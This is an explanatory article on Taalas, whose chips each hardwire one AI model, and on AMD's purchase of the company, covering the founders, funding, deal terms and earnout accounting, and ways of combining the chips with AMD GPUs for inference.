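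Chips for larger models could break even after fewer tokens, because larger models cost more to run on GPUs and each token could save more. Suppose a trillion-weight model needs $23 million worth of masks and the chips save $0.50 per million tokens. They would break even at 46 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of the total in the first example. This estimate assumes that HC2 works as planned, and nobody has measured the $0.50 saving.

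### Who should buy one

The best customer is a company that owns a model and serves it in huge volumes, because it decides when to retire the model and can see how much demand there is before ordering chips. The Next Web expects the buyers to be large AI labs and inference providers. Inference providers are in a weaker position because they have to guess which model their customers will want next year.

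Sorting messages, translating short texts and pulling names and dates out of documents are good candidates for a single-model chip, because a small model can often do them well enough that the operator doesn't need to replace it when a better one comes out. The prompts are short, so they fit in the chip's memory. The operator can also save work that isn't urgent to keep the chips busy at night.

AnySilicon also suggests using the chip for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Agents benefit from speed, but they often have to wait for other software. Techzine points out that a half-second delay hardly matters with today's models but is very long when the model writes thousands of tokens per second. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens and then waits half a second for a web page. Each step takes 0.56 seconds on HC1 and about one second on Cerebras, so the agent is less than twice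 as fast on HC1, even though HC1 writes tokens nine times as fast. HC1 would also be idle for almost 90% of the time unless other agents used it during the waits, and each of them needs its own space in the SRAM.

The best use for such a chip, according to xpu.pub, is in embedded systems, meaning computers inside other products, which rarely get new software and often have to be cheap and use little power. A machine that recognizes the same 200 spoken commands for ten years doesn't need a new model every six months. HC1 uses 200 watts, which is too much for most such products, and Bajic told TBPN that Taalas was concentrating on data centers for now.

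A chip that runs only one model is hardest to justify for a cloud company that rents out dozens of models, because traffic moves between them and each model would need its own stock of chips. It is also hard to justify for coding assistants and other products that compete on having the best model. Their users switch quickly when a better one appears, and getting a 2024 model to answer in a twentieth of a second doesn't improve its answers. Harold thinks a large customer would be more comfortable with a system that keeps most of the work on programmable chips and gives only a stable, heavily used part its own silicon. AMD plans to sell Taalas's technology in combination with its GPUs, so a customer would not have to commit everything to one model.

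## Who founded Taalas, and what did they do before?

Ljubisa Bajic (Ljubiša Bajić in Serbian) started Taalas, whose chips each run a single AI model, after seven years of building chips that can run almost any model. He grew up in Serbia when it was part of Yugoslavia, according to Fortune (2021). After the dot-com boom he designed video encoders at Teralogic and Oak Technology, then moved to AMD, where he became the architect and senior manager of chips that combine a conventional processor with a GPU. He spent a year at Nvidia as a senior architect, returned to AMD for two years as a director of chip design, and left again to start Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016. The Next Platform gives this sequence but few dates. According to Fortune (2021), he designed chips at AMD for more than a decade in all.

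Bajic's co-founders at Tenstorrent, Ivan Hamer and Milos Trajkovic, had also worked at AMD. Their first investor was Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer who had worked for Apple and Tesla and had helped create AMD's Zen processors while Bajic was at AMD. Keller recalls in Electronics For You's *A Deep Dive into AI Processing* that Bajic called him with an idea for a different and better AI processor. Keller invested enough for three people to work on a proof of concept for six months to a year.

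### What Tenstorrent's chips do

A Tenstorrent chip is a grid of small processors, called Tensix tiles, that pass data to one another over an on-chip network. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (Brown and Arshad, 2026) describes two generations. Wormhole has up to 80 tiles and its successor, Blackhole, has up to 140, but Tenstorrent disables some tiles on many chips because of manufacturing defects. The Blackhole that Brown and Arshad tested has 120.

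Each tile has about 1.5 megabytes of SRAM, a unit for matrix arithmetic and five very simple processor cores. Two cores move data, typically one bringing it into the SRAM and the other sending results out. The other three run the arithmetic unit: one loads numbers into it, one sets which calculation it performs, and one writes the results back to the SRAM. Programmers write the instructions for all five cores using software that Tenstorrent publishes openly, so the same chip can run a different model with new software and weights.

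This flexibility doesn't remove the memory bottleneck. The 120 tiles have about 190 megabytes of SRAM in total, so holding Llama 3.1 8B in SRAM at one byte per weight would take at least 43 such chips. Like a GPU, a single Blackhole has to fetch the weights from separate DRAM chips, which hold about 32 gigabytes.

### Keller takes over

On January 6, Tenstorrent (2021) announced that Keller was joining as president, chief technology officer and board member. Bajic remained chief executive. Tenstorrent was then focused mainly on chips for training AI models. It advertised 368 trillion operations per second for Grayskull, the chip it had introduced in 2020. Later in 2021, it raised more than $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

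Two years later the two men swapped jobs. Hemmadi (2023) reported the swap on January 23 in *Tenstorrent names chip veteran as CEO, hires COO from Google*, citing a LinkedIn post by Keller. According to BetaKit, Bajic wrote that as chief technology officer he could give the technology his "full focus". The swap may have happened before it was announced, because Data Center Dynamics dates it to October 2022, but Tenstorrent later dated it to 2023.

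Bajic didn't stay in the new job for long. On April 7, Tenstorrent (2023) announced that he was giving up his full-time role to "pursue new projects" and would remain as an adviser. It gave no other reason. The company had grown to nearly 300 employees in nine locations and planned to bring Grayskull and Wormhole to market later that year.

The Next Platform gives a different account, in which Tenstorrent hired Keller in the fall of 2022 and Bajic decided to leave. That account probably confuses Keller's arrival with his promotion, because by then he had worked there for almost two years. The Next Platform also says Bajic took a six-month break before he began work on Taalas. But according to SiliconANGLE (2024), he founded the company in August 2023, only four months after the April announcement.

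### The other two founders

Lejla Bajic, Taalas's chief operating officer, is married to Ljubisa. She began as a software engineer at Altera, which made chips that customers could reprogram after manufacture, and became a senior engineer at ATI, the Canadian graphics company that AMD bought in 2006. At AMD she rose to senior manager of systems engineering. She took the same job at Tenstorrent in October 2017 and left when her husband did.

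Drago Ignjatovic, the chief technology officer, was a senior design engineer at AMD, where he worked on GPUs and chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. When Ljubisa Bajic left AMD to start Tenstorrent, Ignjatovic took over his job as director of chip design. Nine months later, Ignjatovic followed Bajic to Tenstorrent and became vice president of hardware engineering.

All three had therefore worked together at two companies before they started a third. Most of the engineers they hired came from AMD, Apple, Google, Nvidia and Tenstorrent. Ljubisa Bajic writes that many team members have worked together for more than twenty years.

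### Why Bajic turned to fixed chips

Bajic told Cutress (2021), in *An Interview with Tenstorrent*, that Tenstorrent was working on the right kind of hardware for machine learning but wanted "to go wider than that as well", with designs useful for more than AI. Taalas took the opposite approach, specializing its chips by building AI models into them.

He told The Next Platform, though, that he didn't set out to build a chip that runs only one model. The original aim was to remove the barrier between memory and computing altogether. Putting the weights in read-only memory was basically the only way the founders could see to get a product on a predictable schedule. He didn't want to do three years of research and end up with something that didn't work. After studying the idea in detail, they concluded that it was even better than they had thought. His experience at Tenstorrent may have made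 a predictable schedule more attractive, since that company was still preparing to bring its main products to market seven years after its founding.

Bajic's February 2026 essay, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reverses the order, with "total specialization" as the company's first principle and merging memory with computation as its second. Bajic argues that specialization has always been the surest way to make an important computing task efficient and that no task has ever been as important as AI inference, so each model should have its own chip.

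The history of computing only partly supports this argument. Specialized chips have done very well at jobs that stay the same for years, including the video encoding that Bajic worked on early in his career, where a format can last a decade. But GPUs became the standard hardware for AI after Nvidia made them more programmable, and researchers could keep using them as models changed.

Bajic's other reasons are speed and cost. He writes that coding assistants can take minutes to respond, which breaks a programmer's concentration, and that AI agents need responses within milliseconds. He compares today's AI data centers to ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, and expects something much smaller and cheaper to replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The comparison supports simpler hardware well, but it is a poor argument for fixed models because the small, cheap computers that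 followed ENIAC could run any program.

Keller is still betting on flexibility. In October 2026, Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, more than twice what AMD is paying for Taalas. "We built one architecture and sell it at every size," he said (Scott, 2026, *Tenstorrent secures $1.5 billion USD at $6.2-billion valuation to challenge GPU dominance*). Investors evidently think there is room for a programmable alternative to Nvidia, but Tenstorrent is a much larger company that sells everything from single cards to whole clusters, so its valuation is weak evidence of which design is better.

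### $219 million raised, $30 million spent

Palazzolo reports in *The Startup Flipping Nvidia's Playbook on its Head* that Taalas raised its first $12 million in September 2023, a month after its founding. The company came out of secrecy on March 5, 2024, and announced that it had raised $50 million over two rounds. If the $12 million was the first round, the second brought in $38 million. The lead investors were the venture capital firm Quiet Capital and Pierre Lamond, a venture capitalist who had been in the chip industry since the 1960s. Taalas raised a third round of $169 million in February 2026 from investors including the asset manager Fidelity, bringing the total to $219 million.

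The founders initially promised that one chip would outperform a small GPU data center and make possible a thousandfold improvement in the cost of AI. According to Pulse 2.0's *Taalas*, the company planned to send its first design to the factory in the third quarter of 2024 and supply early customers in the first quarter of 2025. HC1 debuted publicly in February 2026, about a year after the planned first deliveries. By then Bajic was claiming improvements of roughly 10 to 20 times.

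He also wrote that a team of 24 had brought out the first product for just $30 million, and contrasted this with startups that attack a problem like "medieval armies besieging a walled city". The Next Platform, which counted 25 employees, reported that Taalas still had more than $170 million in the bank. So the first two rounds more than covered the cost of HC1, and practically all of the third was still available for later chips.

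Neither figure has a published breakdown, but $30 million is plausible. Twenty-four people working for two and a half years would be 60 person-years, and the actual total was probably lower because Bajic says the team grew slowly. If each person cost $200,000 a year, salaries would take up at most $12 million. That would leave at least $18 million for masks, manufacturing, design software and outside help, which is tight for a chip of this size.

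The count of 24 leaves out some of the people who did the work. Bajic writes that the company relies on "external partners" with decades of shared experience, and someone who worked for it as a contractor wrote The Kaitchup's article. TSMC also helped develop the process for turning a model's weights into a chip. But the team did a lot of work that other startups buy from suppliers. Bajic told The Next Platform that it used no ready-made circuit designs and laid out many circuits by hand, which he called a throwback to the 1970s. Laying out circuits by hand would be impractical for most modern chips, but much of HC1 is presumably the same memory cell repeated billions of times.

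Taalas built HC1 with a small team, but a second product may not be as cheap. HC1 runs a small model on a single chip, while a frontier model needs dozens of chips working together, along with software and support for paying customers. In AMD's announcement of the purchase, Bajic said that joining AMD would give Taalas "the scale, engineering resources and global reach" to move faster.

### The team's place at AMD

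The founders are returning to AMD, which all three had left by October 2017. Bajic and the Toronto team will join AMD's Artificial Intelligence Group, led by Vamsi Boppana, according to Lilly. In its August announcement, AMD praised the "world-class engineering team" but gave no titles for the founders and didn't say how long they had agreed to stay. When the deal closed in November, Boppana said Taalas would help AMD offer customers a wider range of inference hardware, 박 reported.

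Futurum considers the founders' history a large part of what AMD bought. Deciding which parts of a customer's workload to build into hardware and which to leave programmable requires understanding AMD's instruction sets, the basic commands its chips carry out. Futurum expects the founders to make those decisions without years of preparation, but it probably overestimates how current their knowledge is. AMD introduced CDNA, the design family behind its present AI GPUs, in 2020, three years after the last founder left the company. CDNA grew out of AMD's earlier graphics chips, so some of what the founders know will still apply.

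### Another Toronto chip company under American ownership

AMD presented the purchase as good for Canada, calling it part of "a continued commitment to retaining and growing Canadian talent". The company has had a large Canadian operation since it bought ATI, which was based in Markham, just outside Toronto. It has also invested in the Toronto companies Cohere, which develops language models, and Xanadu, which makes quantum computers. But AMD made no promise in the announcement about the number of jobs or how long the Toronto office will stay open.

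The Canadian technology site BetaKit described the sale as one of a series. In 2025, AMD hired the team behind Untether AI, another Toronto developer of inference chips, and Nvidia bought CentML, a Toronto company that makes AI models run more efficiently. Tenstorrent has moved its headquarters to California. With Taalas, four of Toronto's most promising chip startups have now sold to American companies or moved to the United States. Credo, a San Jose company, also bought Hyperlume, an Ottawa chip startup, in 2025. Canada's semiconductor industry has called for a better national plan for "sovereign silicon", meaning chips developed under the country's own control.

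Those concerns are mostly about ownership, because the engineers may well stay in Toronto. If they do, Canada keeps their salaries and skills, but executives in California will decide which chips they design and where AMD builds on the results. Most of the profit from the sale may also go abroad, since Taalas's best-known investors are American. Canadian investors did better with Tenstorrent, even though it moved away. Real Ventures, a Montreal firm that backed it early, sold its stake in 2025 for enough to return its entire $88 million fund, according to Scott.

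American ownership has also helped create Canadian chip startups. Lejla Bajic worked at ATI, and the founders of both Tenstorrent and Taalas worked at AMD before starting their companies. AMD's Canadian operation could produce more founders, but engineers who leave to start their own companies will have to compete for staff with AMD, Nvidia and a much richer Tenstorrent.

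## What did AMD pay, and what do the contingent payments mean?

AMD gave no price when it announced the purchase of Taalas in August. It first disclosed the $2.9 billion figure, including the conditional $1.4 billion, in November, in its report for the quarter that ended on September 26, which 박 cites. Later that month, 103 days after the agreement, AMD announced that the purchase was complete.

Most headlines have given the maximum AMD could pay. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026), for example, gives the purchase price as about $2.9 billion. AMD owes about $1.5 billion of that in any case.

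Even the $1.5 billion may not be exact, because some of the payment is in AMD stock and the quarter ended before the deal closed. If the agreement fixed the number of shares rather than their dollar value, the amount the sellers received depended on AMD's share price in November.

### Seven times the money raised, or thirteen

Taalas had raised $219 million from investors. The guaranteed $1.5 billion is about 7 times that, and the full $2.9 billion is about 13 times. The total could also fall in between. The table shows what AMD should expect to pay at different odds, assuming AMD pays the conditional $1.4 billion either in full or not at all.

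| Chance that AMD owes the conditional part | Expected total | Multiple of the $219 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 billion | 7 |
| 25% | $1.85 billion | 8 |
| 50% | $2.2 billion | 10 |
| 75% | $2.55 billion | 12 |
| 100% | $2.9 billion | 13 |

The investors' combined return is lower than these multiples, because the $219 million bought only part of the company and the founders and employees owned much of the rest. If the investors who put in $169 million in February 2026 got a fifth of Taalas, their share of the guaranteed payment would be $300 million, or 1.8 times their money, and their share of the maximum would be $580 million, or 3.4 times. That would still be a very good result for nine months. Investors from the earlier rounds presumably paid much less per share and did better.

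AMD is paying at least 50 times the $30 million that Bajic said Taalas's first product cost. AMD could have hired engineers and tried to build a similar chip itself for far less than $1.5 billion, but it would have started about three years behind, without Taalas's patents or a team that had already built one.

### Why a buyer pays part of the price later

A contingent payment, often called an earnout, lets a buyer and a seller make a deal even when they disagree about what the company is worth. Suppose that Taalas's owners would accept no less than $2.5 billion, because they are 80% sure that their technology will work for large models. AMD thinks the chance is only 40% and will pay at most $2.2 billion. No fixed price suits both of them. But if AMD offers $1.5 billion now and $1.4 billion if the technology works, then by their own estimates:

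- the owners expect $1.5 billion + 80% × $1.4 billion = $2.62 billion
- AMD expects to pay $1.5 billion + 40% × $1.4 billion = $2.06 billion

Both sides now prefer the deal to walking away. The example ignores the delay before the owners are paid, which would make the offer somewhat less attractive to them. The odds and limits are invented, but the disagreement is plausible because, when AMD agreed to buy Taalas, Taalas had shown only one small model on one chip and had yet to deliver the rest of its plans.

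The contingent payments also protect AMD, because Taalas's engineers know how well the next chip is going and outsiders can't easily check. Owners who expected trouble would want all the money up front, so the owners' willingness to accept nearly half the price later is a mildly encouraging sign about the technology, provided the payment conditions concern the technology.

AMD has used such payments before, though on a much smaller scale. In March 2025 it completed its purchase of ZT Systems, which designed and built servers for large data centers. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the June quarter, breaks down the $4.4 billion price into $3.2 billion in cash, $860 million in stock and $361 million in contingent payments. ZT Systems met all the conditions, and AMD settled the contingent payments in October 2025.

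Contingent payments were therefore about 8% of the ZT Systems price, compared with up to 48% for Taalas. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the $361 million for ZT Systems was the value AMD recorded in its accounts, and the $1.4 billion for Taalas is a maximum. But that can't explain a sixfold difference. ZT Systems was an established business with large customers, while AMD had much less evidence of what Taalas would be worth.

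Earnouts can also lead to disputes after the sale, because the buyer then controls the money, staff and factory time the seller's team needs to meet its targets. In 2024, a Delaware court found that Johnson & Johnson had broken its agreement with the former owners of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, by not putting the promised effort into reaching the milestones. AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its own accelerators, which makes this kind of dispute more likely. If a product combining Taalas's circuits with an AMD GPU arrived a year late, the two sides could easily disagree about who caused the delay. A target such as a working chip that runs a model of a certain size would be easier to judge than a sales target.

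### Hitting a target or staying in the job

박 does not name the conditions. Such conditions usually require the company to reach product or sales milestones, key employees to stay for a certain time, or both. The type of condition affects how AMD accounts for the payments, because US accounting rules treat milestone payments as part of the price of the company and payments for staying as wages.

If the $1.4 billion depends on milestones and goes to all the former owners, AMD has to estimate its value on the day of closing and include it in the purchase price. If the odds of paying it were even, the estimate would be roughly $700 million, and the accounts would show a price of about $2.2 billion. If AMD owes the money in cash, it has to update the estimate every quarter and report the change as a gain or a loss. In this example, AMD would record a $700 million loss if Taalas met every target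 and a $700 million gain if Taalas failed completely. After such a failure, AMD would probably also have to write down the value of the technology, which could more than cancel out the gain. Payments in stock can follow different rules, under which AMD would not update the estimate.

If employees lose the money when they quit, AMD instead leaves it out of the purchase price and records it as an expense over the time they have to stay. This applies even if the employees are former owners and the payment is in the purchase agreement. If the whole $1.4 billion were for staying four years, AMD would record $350 million a year, or about $88 million a quarter. That quarterly expense would equal 3.5% of what AMD spent on research and development in the June quarter.

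Such an expense would be easy to miss in AMD's results. In its June report, AMD counts stock-based pay and "certain compensation charges" from acquisitions under "All Other" rather than against the profits of its business divisions. The Data Center division's results could therefore include the revenue from a Taalas product but not the cost of keeping the people who designed it.

The type of condition also determines who gets the money. Outside investors would share in a milestone payment, but a payment for staying goes only to employees. If the whole $1.4 billion depended on employees staying, the owners would have sold the company for $1.5 billion, and the rest of the $2.9 billion would be employee pay. This seems unlikely. Taalas had about 24 employees in February, so $1.4 billion would come to about $58 million each. The team has probably grown since then, and the founders would get much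 more than the average, but it is still an enormous sum for retaining a small team. A mix of milestone and retention payments is more plausible, since AMD needs both a working product and the people who know how to build it.

### Approvals and investors

In August, AMD said that the purchase required "customary closing conditions and regulatory approvals", but didn't name a regulator. The obvious candidate was Canada's federal government, which can review any foreign takeover of a Canadian company for national security risks under the Investment Canada Act. The largest takeovers must also be of "net benefit" to the country, which the government judges partly by their effect on jobs. This might be one reason AMD's announcement emphasized keeping talent in Canada, although companies often say such things anyway.

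The deal has closed, so AMD must have obtained any approvals it needed. It did so fairly quickly compared with a full antitrust investigation of a large merger, which often takes a year or more. Regulators had little reason to object on competition grounds, because Taalas had barely begun to sell anything and AMD is far behind Nvidia in AI chips.

AMD's share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the purchase, because they had much bigger news to think about at the time. In August, they didn't know the purchase price, and AMD had just published its second-quarter results, according to its list of announcements. The purchase price came out in November, with results for a quarter in which AMD's profit had almost doubled from a year earlier.

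The deal is also small for a company of AMD's size. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding at the end of July, so the guaranteed payment was 92 cents per share and the maximum was $1.78. Even if investors considered Taalas worthless, the cost alone would have justified a fall of less than two dollars in AMD's share price.

### World Labs cost almost three times as much

In the same week, AMD completed its much larger purchase of World Labs, which develops AI models that work with three-dimensional spaces. AMD paid about $8.2 billion, entirely in stock, according to Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover*. The deal, announced in September, was worth 2.8 times the most AMD could pay for Taalas and 5.5 times the guaranteed amount.

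World Labs's co-founder Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist best known for the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures, became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president. She reports directly to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Boppana, who heads the group that Bajic's team joined, is a senior vice president. Judging by price and rank, AMD made a larger commitment to World Labs, even though Taalas makes chips, which are AMD's main business. Both prices were far below the roughly $20 billion that Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay in its 2025 deal with Groq.

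The two deals also divide the risk differently. For World Labs owners who take stock, the payment's value will depend on all of AMD's business, including its sales of GPUs and ordinary processors, and only slightly on World Labs's own work. Nearly half of Taalas's price could depend on what Taalas itself does, or on whether its people stay.

AMD can easily afford Taalas. At the end of June, it had $5.1 billion in cash, $8.0 billion in short-term investments and $3.2 billion of debt. Its operations had generated $5.3 billion in cash in the previous six months. Third-quarter revenue then rose 45% from a year earlier to $13.4 billion, including $8.5 billion from data centers (Blackwood, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, 2026). Profit for the quarter was $2.43 billion (dpa-AFX, *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit*, 2026). Profit for the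 first nine months was $6.1 billion, more than double that of the same period in 2025 (IT之家, *AMD 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 61.08 亿美元，同比增长 116.29%*, 2026).

The table compares the prices with these figures, using cash and research spending from the June quarter and revenue and profit from the September quarter.

| | Taalas, guaranteed | Taalas, maximum | World Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
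| Share of cash and short-term investments | 11% | 22% | 63% |
| Equivalent in weeks of revenue | 1.5 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Equivalent in weeks of profit | 8 | 16 | 44 |
| Equivalent in weeks of research spending | 8 | 15 | 42 |

AMD used no cash for World Labs, so the World Labs percentage in the second row shows only the size of the deal. Paying in stock also has a cost, because each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company. For ZT Systems, AMD used shares it had bought back from investors. It canceled the rest of its repurchased shares in the June quarter, so unless it bought more over the summer, it had to issue new shares for both Taalas and World Labs.

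AMD paid about as much as it spends on research in eight weeks for a team and a working chip, and it will owe up to seven weeks' worth more if the conditions are met. If the technology turns out to be useless, AMD will have to write off much of what it paid. That would be embarrassing but not dangerous, because AMD has $84 billion in assets. Nearly half of that is already goodwill and other intangible assets from earlier acquisitions.

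## How does AMD plan to use Taalas with its GPUs?

In August, AMD said it would add Taalas's technology to its roadmap for future AI chips and develop systems that combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. It also said the technology would complement Helios, its rack-sized AI system, as well as its EPYC server processors and ROCm, the software developers use to run AI models on its GPUs. AMD repeated these plans when the deal closed in November, 박 reported. It has not announced a product name or a date.

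AMD's executives have added very little detail. They have explained why AMD wants a wider range of chips, but not what it will build. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that on the November 3 earnings call, Lisa Su described Taalas only as a developer of specialized chips for fast, efficient inference and said she expected the deal to close by the end of the year. In July, before AMD announced the purchase, Su said there is "no one-size-fits-all" in chips, which The Next Web takes as the reason for the deal. Boppana said in November that inference is changing quickly and that customers need hardware suited to their own workloads.

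The two commitments could lead to very different products. The quickest to build would be a server full of Taalas cards, connected to a rack of Instinct GPUs. HC1 already sits on a standard card, and its server needs two conventional processors, which could be EPYCs. Putting Taalas's circuits in the same package as a GPU would take much longer, because AMD would have to design both parts to fit together. In either case, ROCm would do less on a Taalas chip than on a GPU, since the model is already in the wiring. It would probably mainly choose which chip handles each request and move data between chips.

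### AMD's newest GPU is much closer to HC1

The GPU that AMD would pair with Taalas's chips has far faster memory than the ones in Taalas's launch chart. A Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs with 31 terabytes of HBM, which they can read at a combined 1.7 petabytes per second, according to AMD (2026). Each GPU therefore has about 430 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at about 24 terabytes per second, five times the memory speed of Nvidia's H200 and three times that of the B200.

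The memory of one MI455X would limit it to about 5,600 tokens per second for a single user in Taalas's Llama test with 4-bit weights. HC1 reaches 17,000, about three times as many. Delays in each layer of the model would keep a real GPU well below its limit, so HC1's actual lead is probably bigger, but it is still much smaller than the 48-fold and 73-fold leads Taalas reported over Nvidia's chips. HC1 also uses an older manufacturing process than AMD's GPU, so a newer Taalas chip could widen the lead.

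HC1 lacks memory for long conversations and cannot run another model. A GPU has plenty of memory and can run different models, which is the main argument for combining the two chips. AMD has not said how it would divide the work between them.

### GPUs read the prompt and Taalas chips write the answer

AMD could use GPUs for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and hardwired chips for decode, which needs very fast access to the weights. On July 23, two weeks before the Taalas announcement, AMD (2026) and Cerebras said they would offer a service that splits the work this way, with Helios reading the prompts and Cerebras's wafer-sized chips writing the answers. AMD has not said that Taalas's chips will do the same job, although they would suit it for similar reasons.

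A GPU would first process the whole prompt, building the KV cache and producing the first token of the answer. It would then send that token and the cache to the hardwired chip, which would copy the cache into its SRAM and generate the rest of the answer.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a 1,000-token prompt produces a cache of 131 megabytes at 16 bits per number. An 800-gigabit network card, the kind AMD uses in Helios, could send that in about 1.3 milliseconds. HC1 then takes 59 milliseconds to write a 1,000-token answer, so the transfer adds little time. The GPU can also shorten the delay by sending the first layer's keys and values while it is still working on the later layers.

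Both chips must run the same model because one model's cache is useless in another. Each key and value depends on the weights of its own layer and every earlier layer, and the hardwired chip compares the keys with queries it computes from its own weights. A different model might need a cache of a different size, since Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and the 70B version has 80. Even if two models had the same dimensions, training would have given their keys and values different meanings.

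The GPU and HC1 should also run closely matching versions of the model. HC1 has 3-bit and 6-bit weights, so a GPU running the 16-bit original would produce slightly different keys and values than HC1 would. The operator could avoid this by loading HC1's rounded weights onto the GPU. If the customer uses a LoRA adapter, both chips need a copy.

This arrangement would help most with long prompts. Taalas has not published how fast HC1 processes prompts, but if it does so no faster than it generates answers, an 8,000-token prompt would take almost half a second. An MI455X working at half its peak 8-bit speed could process the same prompt in about 15 milliseconds and send the cache, at 8 bits per number, in about 5 more. With a 1,000-token answer, the whole request would take roughly 80 milliseconds, instead of 530 on HC1 alone.

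The GPU would have plenty of time for other requests. With 1,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, one MI455X running at half speed could keep about 35 HC1 chips busy. A system for a small model would therefore consist mostly of Taalas chips, with a few GPUs.

Splitting the work this way doesn't give HC1 any more SRAM, so a conversation's cache still has to fit there while the chip generates text. But a GPU could store the caches of paused conversations. When an AI agent stops for half a second to load a web page, HC1 could send the agent's cache to a GPU and fetch another agent's. At 8 bits per number, a 2,048-token cache is 134 megabytes, so each transfer would take between one and two milliseconds. HC1 could then serve many agents in turn, even though only a few of their caches fit in its memory at once.

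AMD and Cerebras predict that their combined system could produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras's chips alone. This is plausible because a Cerebras chip can't generate answers while it's processing prompts. But the figure comes from the companies' own modeling of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) points out that it doesn't compare the combination with Nvidia's hardware or with AMD's GPUs alone. At the announcement, the companies hadn't disclosed the price, the supported models or how the two systems would connect. Cerebras is working on a similar service with Amazon, whose Trainium chips would do the prefill.

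The fivefold figure is weak evidence about Taalas. A Cerebras wafer uses far more power than an HC1 card, so taking prefill off the wafer may save much more energy than taking it off the card. Cerebras can also load a new model onto its chips. If a customer of a combined AMD and Taalas system changed models, the GPUs would have to do both prefill and decode until new hardwired chips arrived.

### A small hardwired model makes guesses for a large one

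Another way to divide the work would be speculative decoding, in which a small model on a Taalas chip guesses the next few tokens and a much larger model on GPUs checks them. AMD has not said it plans to use Taalas this way either.

Suppose the small model drafts four tokens. The large model processes all four in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. This works because the draft supplies the tokens that the large model would otherwise have to generate one by one. At each position, the large model calculates which token it would have generated. It keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with its own and discards the rest. If all four match, it adds a fifth token, because the same pass has already produced the scores for it.

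So every check yields at least one token. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, there is a probability *a* of getting a second token, *a*² of getting a third, and so on. With *k* drafted tokens, the average is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to 3.36 tokens per check. The formula assumes every token is equally easy to guess, but in practice the acceptance rate is high for predictable text, such as the closing lines of a computer program, and lower where several next words would be plausible.

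The speed also depends on how long the drafting takes:

tokens per second = expected tokens per check ÷ (time per check + *k* × time per drafted token)

The next table compares drafting on HC1 with drafting by a small model on a GPU. It assumes that the large model takes 10 milliseconds per check, so that it would write 100 tokens per second alone, and that it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. Drafting a token takes 1 millisecond on the GPU and 0.059 milliseconds on HC1.

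| Tokens drafted | Expected tokens per check | Tokens per second, GPU drafts | Tokens per second, HC1 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.36 | 240 | 328 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 240 | 413 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 188 | 447 |

HC1 drafts so quickly that the operator can use longer drafts, whereas on the GPU a longer draft eventually takes more time than it saves. HC1 drafts 17 times as fast as the GPU but doesn't even double the speed of the answer, because the checks take most of the time. However long the draft is, each check yields at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) tokens on average, which is five when *a* is 0.8, so this system could generate at most 500 tokens per second.

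Making the draft model more accurate would help more than making it faster. If the large model accepted 90% of the tokens, a 16-token draft would yield 8.3 tokens per check, and the speed would rise to about 760 tokens per second. GPU operators usually choose a very small draft model, or a small module built into the large one, to keep drafting time short. A hardwired chip could use a bigger and more accurate draft model with almost no added drafting time, which is probably its best advantage here.

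Several of HC1's weaknesses would also matter less. The low precision of its weights would cause more rejected guesses but wouldn't make the answer worse, because the large model determines every token. When the software picks tokens at random according to their scores, it needs a more careful acceptance test, but the results still follow the large model's probabilities exactly. HC1 could also drop the early parts of a long conversation. Its guesses might get worse, but the GPUs would still have the full text.

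The two models don't have to share a KV cache. Each check requires sending only a few token IDs between them, or a few megabytes if the acceptance test also uses the draft model's probabilities. Both models must divide text into the same tokens. Llama 3.1 8B can draft for the 70B and 405B versions because all three use the same vocabulary.

That requirement is much looser than having to run an identical model, so a draft chip could stay useful for longer. If the developer releases a better large model with the same vocabulary, the operator can load it onto the GPUs and keep the old draft chip. The acceptance rate may fall, but a new LoRA adapter could recover some of it. A new vocabulary or a large model that comes with a good draft module, as DeepSeek R1 does, would be a bigger problem.

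In the 16-token example, HC1 would draft only 9% of the time, so one chip could serve about 11 users. Based on AMD's figures, an MI455X can process roughly 400 tokens for each read of a model's 4-bit weights before the arithmetic takes longer than the read. Checking a 16-token draft means processing 17 tokens, so the GPU could check drafts for about 25 users before the checks started to slow down. The GPU would also waste much of its work, since it keeps fewer than five of every 17 tokens it processes. An operator with full batches would do better with short drafts or none.

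### Experts in wiring, conversations in HBM

Alternatively, Taalas's chips could hold the experts in a mixture-of-experts model while GPUs handle attention, the KV cache and everything else that changes. Harold, who credits this idea to the Chinese industry commentator Yao Jinxin, expects AMD to divide the work differently but thinks the principle is sound.

The experts contain about 97% of DeepSeek R1's weights, so moving them to other chips would free nearly all of the GPUs' memory for conversations. It would also solve the problem of HC1's small SRAM, because the cache would stay on the GPUs.

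Each token would have to go from the GPUs to the hardwired chips and back in every layer with experts, which would add delay. R1 has 58 of these layers, so each token would make 116 crossings. Each crossing would carry only about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits, but if it took five microseconds, the crossings alone would take 0.58 milliseconds per token and limit one user to about 1,700 tokens per second. That is still very fast for a model this size, but only about a seventh of the 12,000 that Taalas simulated with everything on its own chips. Putting the hardwired chips in the same package as the GPUs would reduce the delay.

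The table compares the three arrangements.

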